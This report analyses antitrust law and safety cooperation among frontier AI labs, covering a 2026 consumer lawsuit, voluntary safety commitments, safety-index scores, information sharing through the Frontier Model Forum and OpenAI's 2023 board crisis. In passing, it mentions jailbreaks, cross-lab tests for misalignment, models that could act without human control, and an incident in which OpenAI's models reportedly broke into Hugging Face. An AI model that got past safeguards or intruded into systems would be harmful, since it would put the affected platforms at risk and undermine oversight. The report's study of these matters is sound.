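On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as SpaceX's AI business is now known, alleging that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

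As Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat the essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed pacing as an offer, and the other companies' supportive replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs present as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver, which they present as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

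The companies can argue that supporting an idea in public is different from agreeing to carry it out. *Twombly* will help them if the plaintiffs cannot show in their complaint what each company promised to do. The plaintiffs' best answer is a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That shows contact between rivals, but they could have been working on testing or security. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because they sued six days after Amodei's essay.

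The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they do not need to. They also make no exception for companies with unusual ownership. The defendants include two public benefit corporations, a company controlled by its founder and a subsidiary of a listed company, but the plaintiffs' lead lawyer described them all as "for profit" technology companies.

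The plaintiffs seek triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement. Large antitrust cases usually take many months to reach a first ruling on whether they can proceed, so the claims were probably still untested in early December 2026. The suit can affect cooperation long before a judge decides it, because the companies' lawyers now know that plaintiffs will use any enthusiastic public statement as evidence.

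### Do the labs need an exemption?

The government has offered companies less guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for projects that were very unlikely to harm competition, for instance because at least three other independent research efforts could compete with them. Few partnerships between frontier labs would have met these conditions, but Felstead argues that new guidelines could include a zone for AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public consultation on new guidance, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI labs.

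Guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs, so Felstead also proposes two changes to the law. Congress could extend the act on cooperative research to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. It could also exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed something close to the second idea. According to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), their bill would let AI developers share information and coordinate defenses against model theft, cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and the loss of control over advanced systems. It would not protect price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts. Google and several AI safety groups support the bill.

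The bill might cover a short joint halt after a specific incident, because it allows companies to coordinate their responses to a loss of control. It would be a weak basis for a general slowdown, since its sponsors present it mainly as a way to stop China from copying American models. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but the *Buist* plaintiffs stated in September that Congress had still not enacted any exemption.

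The labs' wider request, for an exemption that would let them slow down together, has met more resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration suspects the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown that binds only the leading labs would give smaller developers time to catch up. It would protect the leaders mainly if it came with licenses or tests that newcomers could not afford, or if the leaders used the time to agree on prices and customers.

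Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption, for less political reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, asked a panel of experts whether labs that agree to slow down need special protection. The most common answer was that labs do not need an exemption but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the government should regulate AI directly because the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first.

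The case for an exemption is strongest for the agreements at the bottom of the risk table. One of the Chamber's experts, who also preferred guidance, doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows officials to weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, safety benefits could not justify a pause under the rule of reason, however sincere its purpose, and new guidelines could not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. Felstead adds that a lab's lawyers have to consider the prospect of years of litigation even if they expect to win.

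The critics have the better argument on shared tests and incident reports. Labs can already do much of this lawfully, as their information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum suggests, and clear guidance would probably reassure most of them. A binding pause, however, needs action by Congress or the president. Congress could permit the labs to agree to one, but this would help only if the owners of every important lab wanted to join, since a founder or parent company that preferred to race could refuse. Congress could instead order all the labs to stop, which would bind even those whose owners objected.

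## Which labs signed and kept safety commitments

Competition law poses few obstacles to public safety pledges in which each lab sets its own limits. Between 2023 and 2026, governments asked the largest AI developers to sign at least five agreements of roughly this kind. If control by a mission-focused body makes a lab more cooperative, OpenAI and Anthropic should have signed more of these agreements than other companies and kept more of their promises.

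### Five agreements

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set.

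The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the code, but following it is one way to show that they do. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most advanced models. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters. It adds that xAI signed only the safety chapter and must therefore show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

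Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way.

Two more agreements followed in the autumn of 2026. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, France organized the Paris Call, which is based on the premise that no state or company can manage the risks of frontier models alone (Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral,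 but Google and Meta did not. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

| Type of owner | Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-controlled | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mission-controlled | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
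| Founder-controlled | Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Founder-controlled | Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Founder-controlled | SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No report that it signed |
| Many shareholders, none in control | Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Founders and private investors | Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the table that signed all five agreements. Google and Microsoft signed four each, and each agreement had at least two signatories among the other five companies. Some gaps have little to do with attitudes to safety. Musk announced xAI only nine days before the White House event in July 2023, and Mistral is not an American company.

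xAI's record also shows that a lab does not need a public mission to sign. It joined the Seoul commitments in the same month that it gave up its benefit corporation status, and signed the EU's safety chapter the following year.

### How much seven companies can prove

If ownership had no effect on signing and two of the seven companies happened to sign everything, the probability that those two would be OpenAI and Anthropic is one in 21, or 4.8%, because seven companies form 21 possible pairs. Researchers often treat a result as statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Even a perfect split between these two companies and the other five only just meets this threshold, and any weaker pattern would miss it. Excluding xAI and Mistral, which had little opportunity to sign the first White House commitments, raises the probability to one in ten.

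The calculation also assumes that someone chose this comparison before seeing the data. A researcher could rank these companies by how early they signed, how many promises they kept, or how much they published, for example. With ten unrelated measures, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about a 39% chance of taking the top two places on at least one by luck.

OpenAI and Anthropic also aren't really separate cases, because Anthropic's founders previously worked at OpenAI and helped form its early thinking about safety. If this shared history makes the two labs closer to one observation than two, the odds are about one in six.

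### Scores for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has the broadest comparison of what the companies actually did. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

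The 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), which covered seven companies.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes |
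| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Not graded | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.37 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

The two mission-controlled labs came first and second in both editions. If nine companies were ranked at random, the chance of these two taking the top two places would be one in 36. The two editions are not independent tests, because they cover mostly the same companies and many of the same experts took part in both.

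In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged a score of 2.47, against 0.93 for the other seven companies. Ownership probably matters less than this gap suggests. OpenAI's score is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's, and the largest gap among the top four companies is between Google DeepMind and Meta, neither of which is mission-controlled. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind also fell from 0.88 to 0.65 in a year, although the institute added and changed some indicators during that time.

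Scores also changed a good deal at companies where the same person stayed in control, so the type of owner cannot explain those changes. Meta's score rose by a quarter of a point while Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, and the experts noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after the leadership of its AI division changed. xAI's score fell by almost half under Musk.

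The companies' rankings divide even more sharply by whether they answered the Future of Life Institute's survey than by who owns them. The five that returned the 2026 survey took the top five places, which had a 1 in 126 probability of happening by chance. The method partly explains this, since answering the survey earns credit and gives the experts more to reward. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one, so its lower score may partly reflect its failure to respond. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

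### Does the index reward legal structure?

One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. OpenAI and Anthropic can earn points for the structures themselves, so using the index to show that such structures lead to better safety is partly circular.

The effect is probably small. The indicator is one of four in the governance area, and governance is one of six areas. With equal weights, the indicator would make up one twenty-fourth of the total and could move a company's score by at most 0.18, which is less than OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind. But the experts did not have to use equal weights, so a safer test is to leave out governance entirely.

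Converted back into numbers, the letter grades for the other five areas average about 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind and 1.00 for Meta. The order stays the same, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are almost level. These averages are approximate because the institute rounds its letter grades.

Signing commitments also counts towards the scores, because five of the ten indicators in the information-sharing area concern voluntary cooperation, including the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Excluding that area as well leaves averages of 2.25 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI and 1.83 for Google DeepMind. So neither kind of circularity explains why the mission-controlled labs score higher, though OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is too small to be strong evidence.

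The governance area contains one clean division by ownership. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, which tells employees how to report dangers and what protection they have. Outsiders, including rival labs, can therefore see how employees at these two companies might report a danger. The institute rated the two policies similarly to Google's, giving Anthropic's 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4. It used Google's survey answers for details that Google had not made public.

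The two mission-controlled labs also differ in their politics. The experts described Anthropic's engagement with safety laws as generally positive and that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile. OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, but this duty does not extend to lobbying, so the nonprofit's control may have had little influence here.

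### Safety frameworks

The best evidence that mission-controlled labs lead others is the order in which companies published safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, the deadline set at Seoul. One would expect this order if the first two labs had shown that such a document was workable and governments had then asked the other labs for one.

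Later companies copied the type of document more than its contents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so even Anthropic could have improved considerably by borrowing from its competitors.

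This comparison is less open to the charge of circularity because a company with ordinary shareholders could meet its governance criteria, which cover risk officers, audits, board oversight and similar matters. Anthropic was the only one of the 12 companies to describe in detail an executive responsible for risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a similar role, and most of the others scored zero on this criterion.

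All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. That may be the most serious weakness for coordination, because two labs can both promise to stop at a "severe" risk and still disagree, in good faith, about whether either has reached it.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. The index has a little information about practice. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into effect, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. This split does not follow ownership. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework two years later.

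*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) found a similar gap between promises and visible action. It scored 16 signers of the 2023 commitments on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, but other labs had no way to know.

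### The promise to pause

Stopping work on a dangerous model is the most demanding promise in any of these documents and the closest to a joint slowdown. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind's current framework in effect cancels the commitments in earlier versions.

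Two of these labs are mission-controlled and two belong to founder-controlled companies, so ownership made no visible difference to whether a lab retreated. OpenAI and Anthropic did not set an example for other labs on this promise. One of the experts argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, which would mean that other labs follow a leader when it weakens its commitments as well as when it strengthens them.

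Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement. The experts worry most that every lab can now point to its least careful competitor to justify weakening its own pledges. But a promise that depends on others can still help in an assurance game if it states exactly what the others must do and everyone can check whether they have done it. The current frameworks mostly don't specify what other labs must do or how to verify it.

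### Other explanations for the pattern

The founders' beliefs could explain both the unusual ownership and the signatures. People who fear that AI could be catastrophic are more likely to give a trust or a charity power over their company and to sign a safety pledge. If so, handing Meta to a trust would change little unless the trust also replaced the people running it. Nobody assigned these structures to labs at random, so a table of signatures cannot separate the effect of a structure from that of the people who chose it.

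Differences in the companies' customers explain who signed the EU code at least as well as differences in ownership do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Amazon and IBM all signed the full code, and all sell AI services to businesses. A European bank or hospital has good reason to prefer a supplier that follows the code. Meta, which did not sign, earns most of its money from advertising and has less to gain from reassuring such customers.

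Signing the EU code also had legal advantages. Bertuzzi (2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*) reported that signers could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. In the United States, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. By September, both companies therefore had a strong reason to be on good terms with the White House, regardless of who appointed their boards. National politics may also have mattered, since Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, while Microsoft and Mistral did the opposite.

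Market position may be the best rival explanation for the index scores. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies racing hardest toward the frontier, and these four also have the highest safety scores. Leading labs can afford large safety teams, face more questions from governments and journalists, and may welcome rules they already meet. Market position also explains why Google DeepMind scores near the top, which mission control does not.

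These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a lab changed owners but kept the same staff, customers and competitive position. The nearest case is OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's score rose slightly between the two summer editions, even though it had given up its profit cap. But the nonprofit kept control of the board, so this is a weak test of what losing that control would do.

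### Why signing is a weak measure of coordination

The pattern of signing modestly supports the idea that mission-controlled labs join more readily. However, all seven companies in the table signed the Seoul commitments despite their different types of ownership. Agreement was easy there because each company could choose its own thresholds.

Signing commitments also predicts a lab's conduct poorly. Mistral signed the full EU code, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, but came last in the 2026 index. Meta refused to sign the EU code and scored four times as high as Mistral.

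Labs coordinate when one acts differently because of what another does or promises. Most of these signatures show only that several companies agreed to requests from the same government. The companies made their promises to the public or to officials, so a lab that kept its promises had no claim against one that broke them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and judges the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

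Better evidence would come from cases in which a lab gave something up, such as delaying a profitable model because a rival had agreed to do the same, or keeping a safeguard after a rival dropped it. Changes in a framework's wording are also evidence, because they show which commitments a company no longer wants to be held to.

That wording is starting to have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes a specific promise somewhat more credible to other labs, but it also gives every company, whoever owns it, a reason to promise less.

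## What rival labs tell each other about risks

Besides making pledges to governments, labs help each other directly by passing on warnings, testing each other's models and lending tools. This help can be a bigger sacrifice for a lab than signing a pledge. If mission-controlled labs care less about beating their rivals, they should be more willing to help.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Of the six members, Anthropic and OpenAI are mission-controlled, Google and Meta are controlled by their founders, and Amazon and Microsoft have many shareholders but no controlling one. SpaceX is the only one of the six main American labs outside the Forum. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members either.

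According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for managing their risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. None of these requirements concerns ownership. Mistral had published no safety framework by mid-2026, so it would probably not qualify. SpaceX's absence is harder to interpret, because xAI has published a framework and outsiders do not know whether either company ever applied to join.

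All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by letting a model act without human control

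Sharing is voluntary and, for now, open only to members. The categories do not include training plans, computing power or release dates. Labs would need this information to check a pacing agreement, but competition law makes it risky to exchange. The categories also do not specifically include accidents. A lab whose own model caused harm could report it as a dangerous capability, but the Forum treats incident reporting as a related system that is still being developed.

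Some sharing began before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Frontier Model Forum helped brief researchers at the other companies. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on dangerous biology and hacking questions. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum, which would partly address the complaint that only members benefit.

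### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on August 27. They wanted to find problems that their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The labs tested for invented facts and for misalignment, which is behavior that a model's developers did not intend.

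The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to assist with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, whereas its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. These models are now obsolete, but the results show that both labs were willing to publish findings that favored a competitor.

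Each lab gained a second opinion and some public credit, and gave up little, because the models were already on sale and any paying customer could have run many of the same tests. Neither lab appears to have published results from a second round, although both have released several generations of models since.

Anthropic was much less generous with other kinds of access. That same August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, complaining that OpenAI's staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety evaluations. Each company had the same owners in both cases, so Anthropic must have treated them differently because of what OpenAI could do with the access.

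### Evidence that Chinese companies copy American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission by sending a lab's model huge numbers of questions. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it.

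OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a warning about such copying in February 2026. On April 6 they announced that they were sharing methods of detecting it and information about users who break their terms, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commercial blog post that relays Bloomberg's reporting. They share this information through the Frontier Model Forum. If OpenAI blocks a group of suspicious accounts, for example, Anthropic and Google can look for the same pattern before the group turns to them.

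All three companies have a commercial reason to take part, because a cheap copy can take customers from any of them. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that they would share information when doing so would hurt them. Google's participation also suggests that a lab does not need a public mission to join when its own business is at risk.

### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shares a tool rather than a warning. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release. It gave selected organizations access so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic in AI. They are also its investors or suppliers, so business ties may explain the choice of partners just as well as concern for security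 does.

One objection to Glasswing is that it leaves organizations outside the program exposed. Meserole says AI is especially dangerous for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, because it makes attacking them cheap enough to be worthwhile. These organizations are also the least likely to win a place in a program for major technology companies. They benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they cannot run the model on their own systems.

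Some restriction was reasonable, because giving everyone access would have helped attackers too. But one company chose who could take part, which is more troubling because it could favor its customers or shut out a rival. OpenAI runs its own program for trusted security specialists, Trusted Access for Cyber. The two mission-controlled labs therefore have separate programs rather than a shared one with agreed admission rules.

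### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

The most consequential exchange was mainly between the labs and the US government. Cryptography uses very hard mathematical problems to protect bank payments, messages and software updates. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They confirmed this in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards that the US government wants organizations to adopt.

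VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about unexpectedly rapid progress. The administration asked the labs to pause this research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

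*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused AI cryptography research. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) gives the dates from the same report. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, Google's came almost to a standstill in November, and news of OpenAI's pause emerged on November 30. Because the dates are staggered, the labs seem more likely to have responded separately to a government request than to have promised each other to stop. Still, three competitors with different owners did stop a promising line of research at about the same time.

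On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the newer post-quantum cryptography standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Meta and SpaceX did not sign it. Most of the signers run cloud services or other basic internet infrastructure, which may explain who signed better than ownership does. Meta's absence is still slightly puzzling, since its WhatsApp service encrypts messages for billions of people.

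*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials and companies gave such different impressions of the danger that week that even security experts struggled to judge it. The statement of December 5 was partly meant to calm the public. Because it was joint, it also made it harder for either lab to advertise the discovery as proof that it was ahead. It gave the NSA early notice and everyone who depends on encryption time to replace it. Both labs also brought forward their plans to upgrade their own systems to the first half of 2027.

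The two labs did not disclose their methods, exactly when they made the discoveries, or whether they had shown each other the mathematics. Each lab could have learned only that the other had found something, which would have been enough to write the statement.

The statement is also in tension with the reported pauses, because the companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies can comply with an official request and dispute its reasoning without being hypocritical, but this suggests that the pauses depend on continued government pressure. Faisal reports that the NSA is now considering lasting rules, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at important findings.

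### Does the owner or the threat decide who shares?

| Exchange | Mission-controlled labs | Other companies | What they shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, March 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Model weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Joint evaluation, summer 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | None | Safety test results for public models |
| Model copying, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google | Ways to detect copying |
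| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Access to a restricted model |
| Statement of December 5, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | None | Confirmation that both had found weaknesses |

The type of owner does not decide which companies share. Microsoft and Amazon have ordinary shareholders, yet Microsoft helped found the Forum and Amazon signed its agreement. Founder control does not keep companies away either, since Google took part in most of these exchanges and Meta belongs to the Forum. SpaceX has stayed out of all five exchanges, but xAI was among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to let the US government review models before release, according to a Guardian report that Meserole cites. SpaceX may be more willing to share with officials than with competitors.

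A common outside threat explains more of what the labs tell each other. Jailbreaks, model theft, copying and hacking all involve an opponent outside the group, and a company that warns its rivals can expect useful warnings in return. The same motive brought together a much larger group in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

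The main exception is the joint evaluation, in which OpenAI and Anthropic faced no common enemy and each risked embarrassment. If two of the Forum's six members had paired up at random, the chance that they would be the two mission-controlled labs was one in 15. This gives some support to the ownership explanation, but the two labs' shared history may also have made it easier for their researchers to work together. A comparable exchange between, say, Google and Microsoft would show that a public mission is not necessary, while a refusal by either to take part would be evidence that it is.

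Google did not sign the December 5 statement, which makes it look like a second case. The simplest explanation is that the statement concerned discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google had made less progress. Google did report its work to the NSA and later paused it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three labs had also been planning a common standards body since September. Being at the frontier seems to predict membership of this group better than having an unusual board does, although the group has only three companies.

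Mission-controlled labs also keep secrets, as Anthropic's cryptography research shows. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use. In late November it also announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Under the same ownership, it withheld the methods behind the weaknesses in current systems, where publication was more dangerous.

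That silence had a good safety reason, so it does not show that Anthropic was protecting its business. There is less evidence about whether labs hide failures to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to stop its models from breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the break-in was already public. A stronger test would be whether a lab warns its competitors about a serious failure that nobody outside has noticed.

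### What outsiders cannot see

The Forum has reported that its members share information, but not how often or how quickly they share it, or which members do so. These details matter because a member can benefit without contributing. If each of the six members reported ten weaknesses a year, each would receive 50 reports from the others, and a member that reported none would still receive 50. Mission-controlled labs might contribute most of the reports while shareholder-owned labs mainly read them, or the reverse.

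The agreement is not public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online discussion forum, notes that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The same comment gives a good reason for some privacy: a lab's lawyers and press officers may let it share safety research with other labs when they would block publication. The most useful exchanges may therefore be ones that outsiders never hear about, and the known cases probably overrepresent those that made the participants look good.

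The cryptography talks stayed secret for months, so a lab's public silence is poor evidence that it has told nobody. Private reports to the government make it even harder to tell what labs have told each other, because officials may know that several labs have found the same danger before the labs do. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might make their private reports public. The Forum could act without waiting for Congress by publishing the number of reports from each member and the typical delay between a discovery and a warning. Those figures would reveal no dangerous details, and researchers could use them to test the effect of ownership more directly than with any list of members.

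## What happened when investors and safety mandates clashed inside a lab

A safety warning is useful as soon as a rival receives it, but a promise to slow down has to be kept for months while the people who lose money by it look for a way out. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each faced decisions in which safety and commercial interests appeared to conflict. A rival could have learned from those decisions how reliable the two labs' promises were.

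### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary and had no duty to protect its investors, as Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

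On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors used this power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

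Microsoft publicly supported the new leadership while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On November 19 the board appointed an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. The next day, at least 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

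The board gave in on November 22, five days after the dismissal. Altman returned as chief executive, D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

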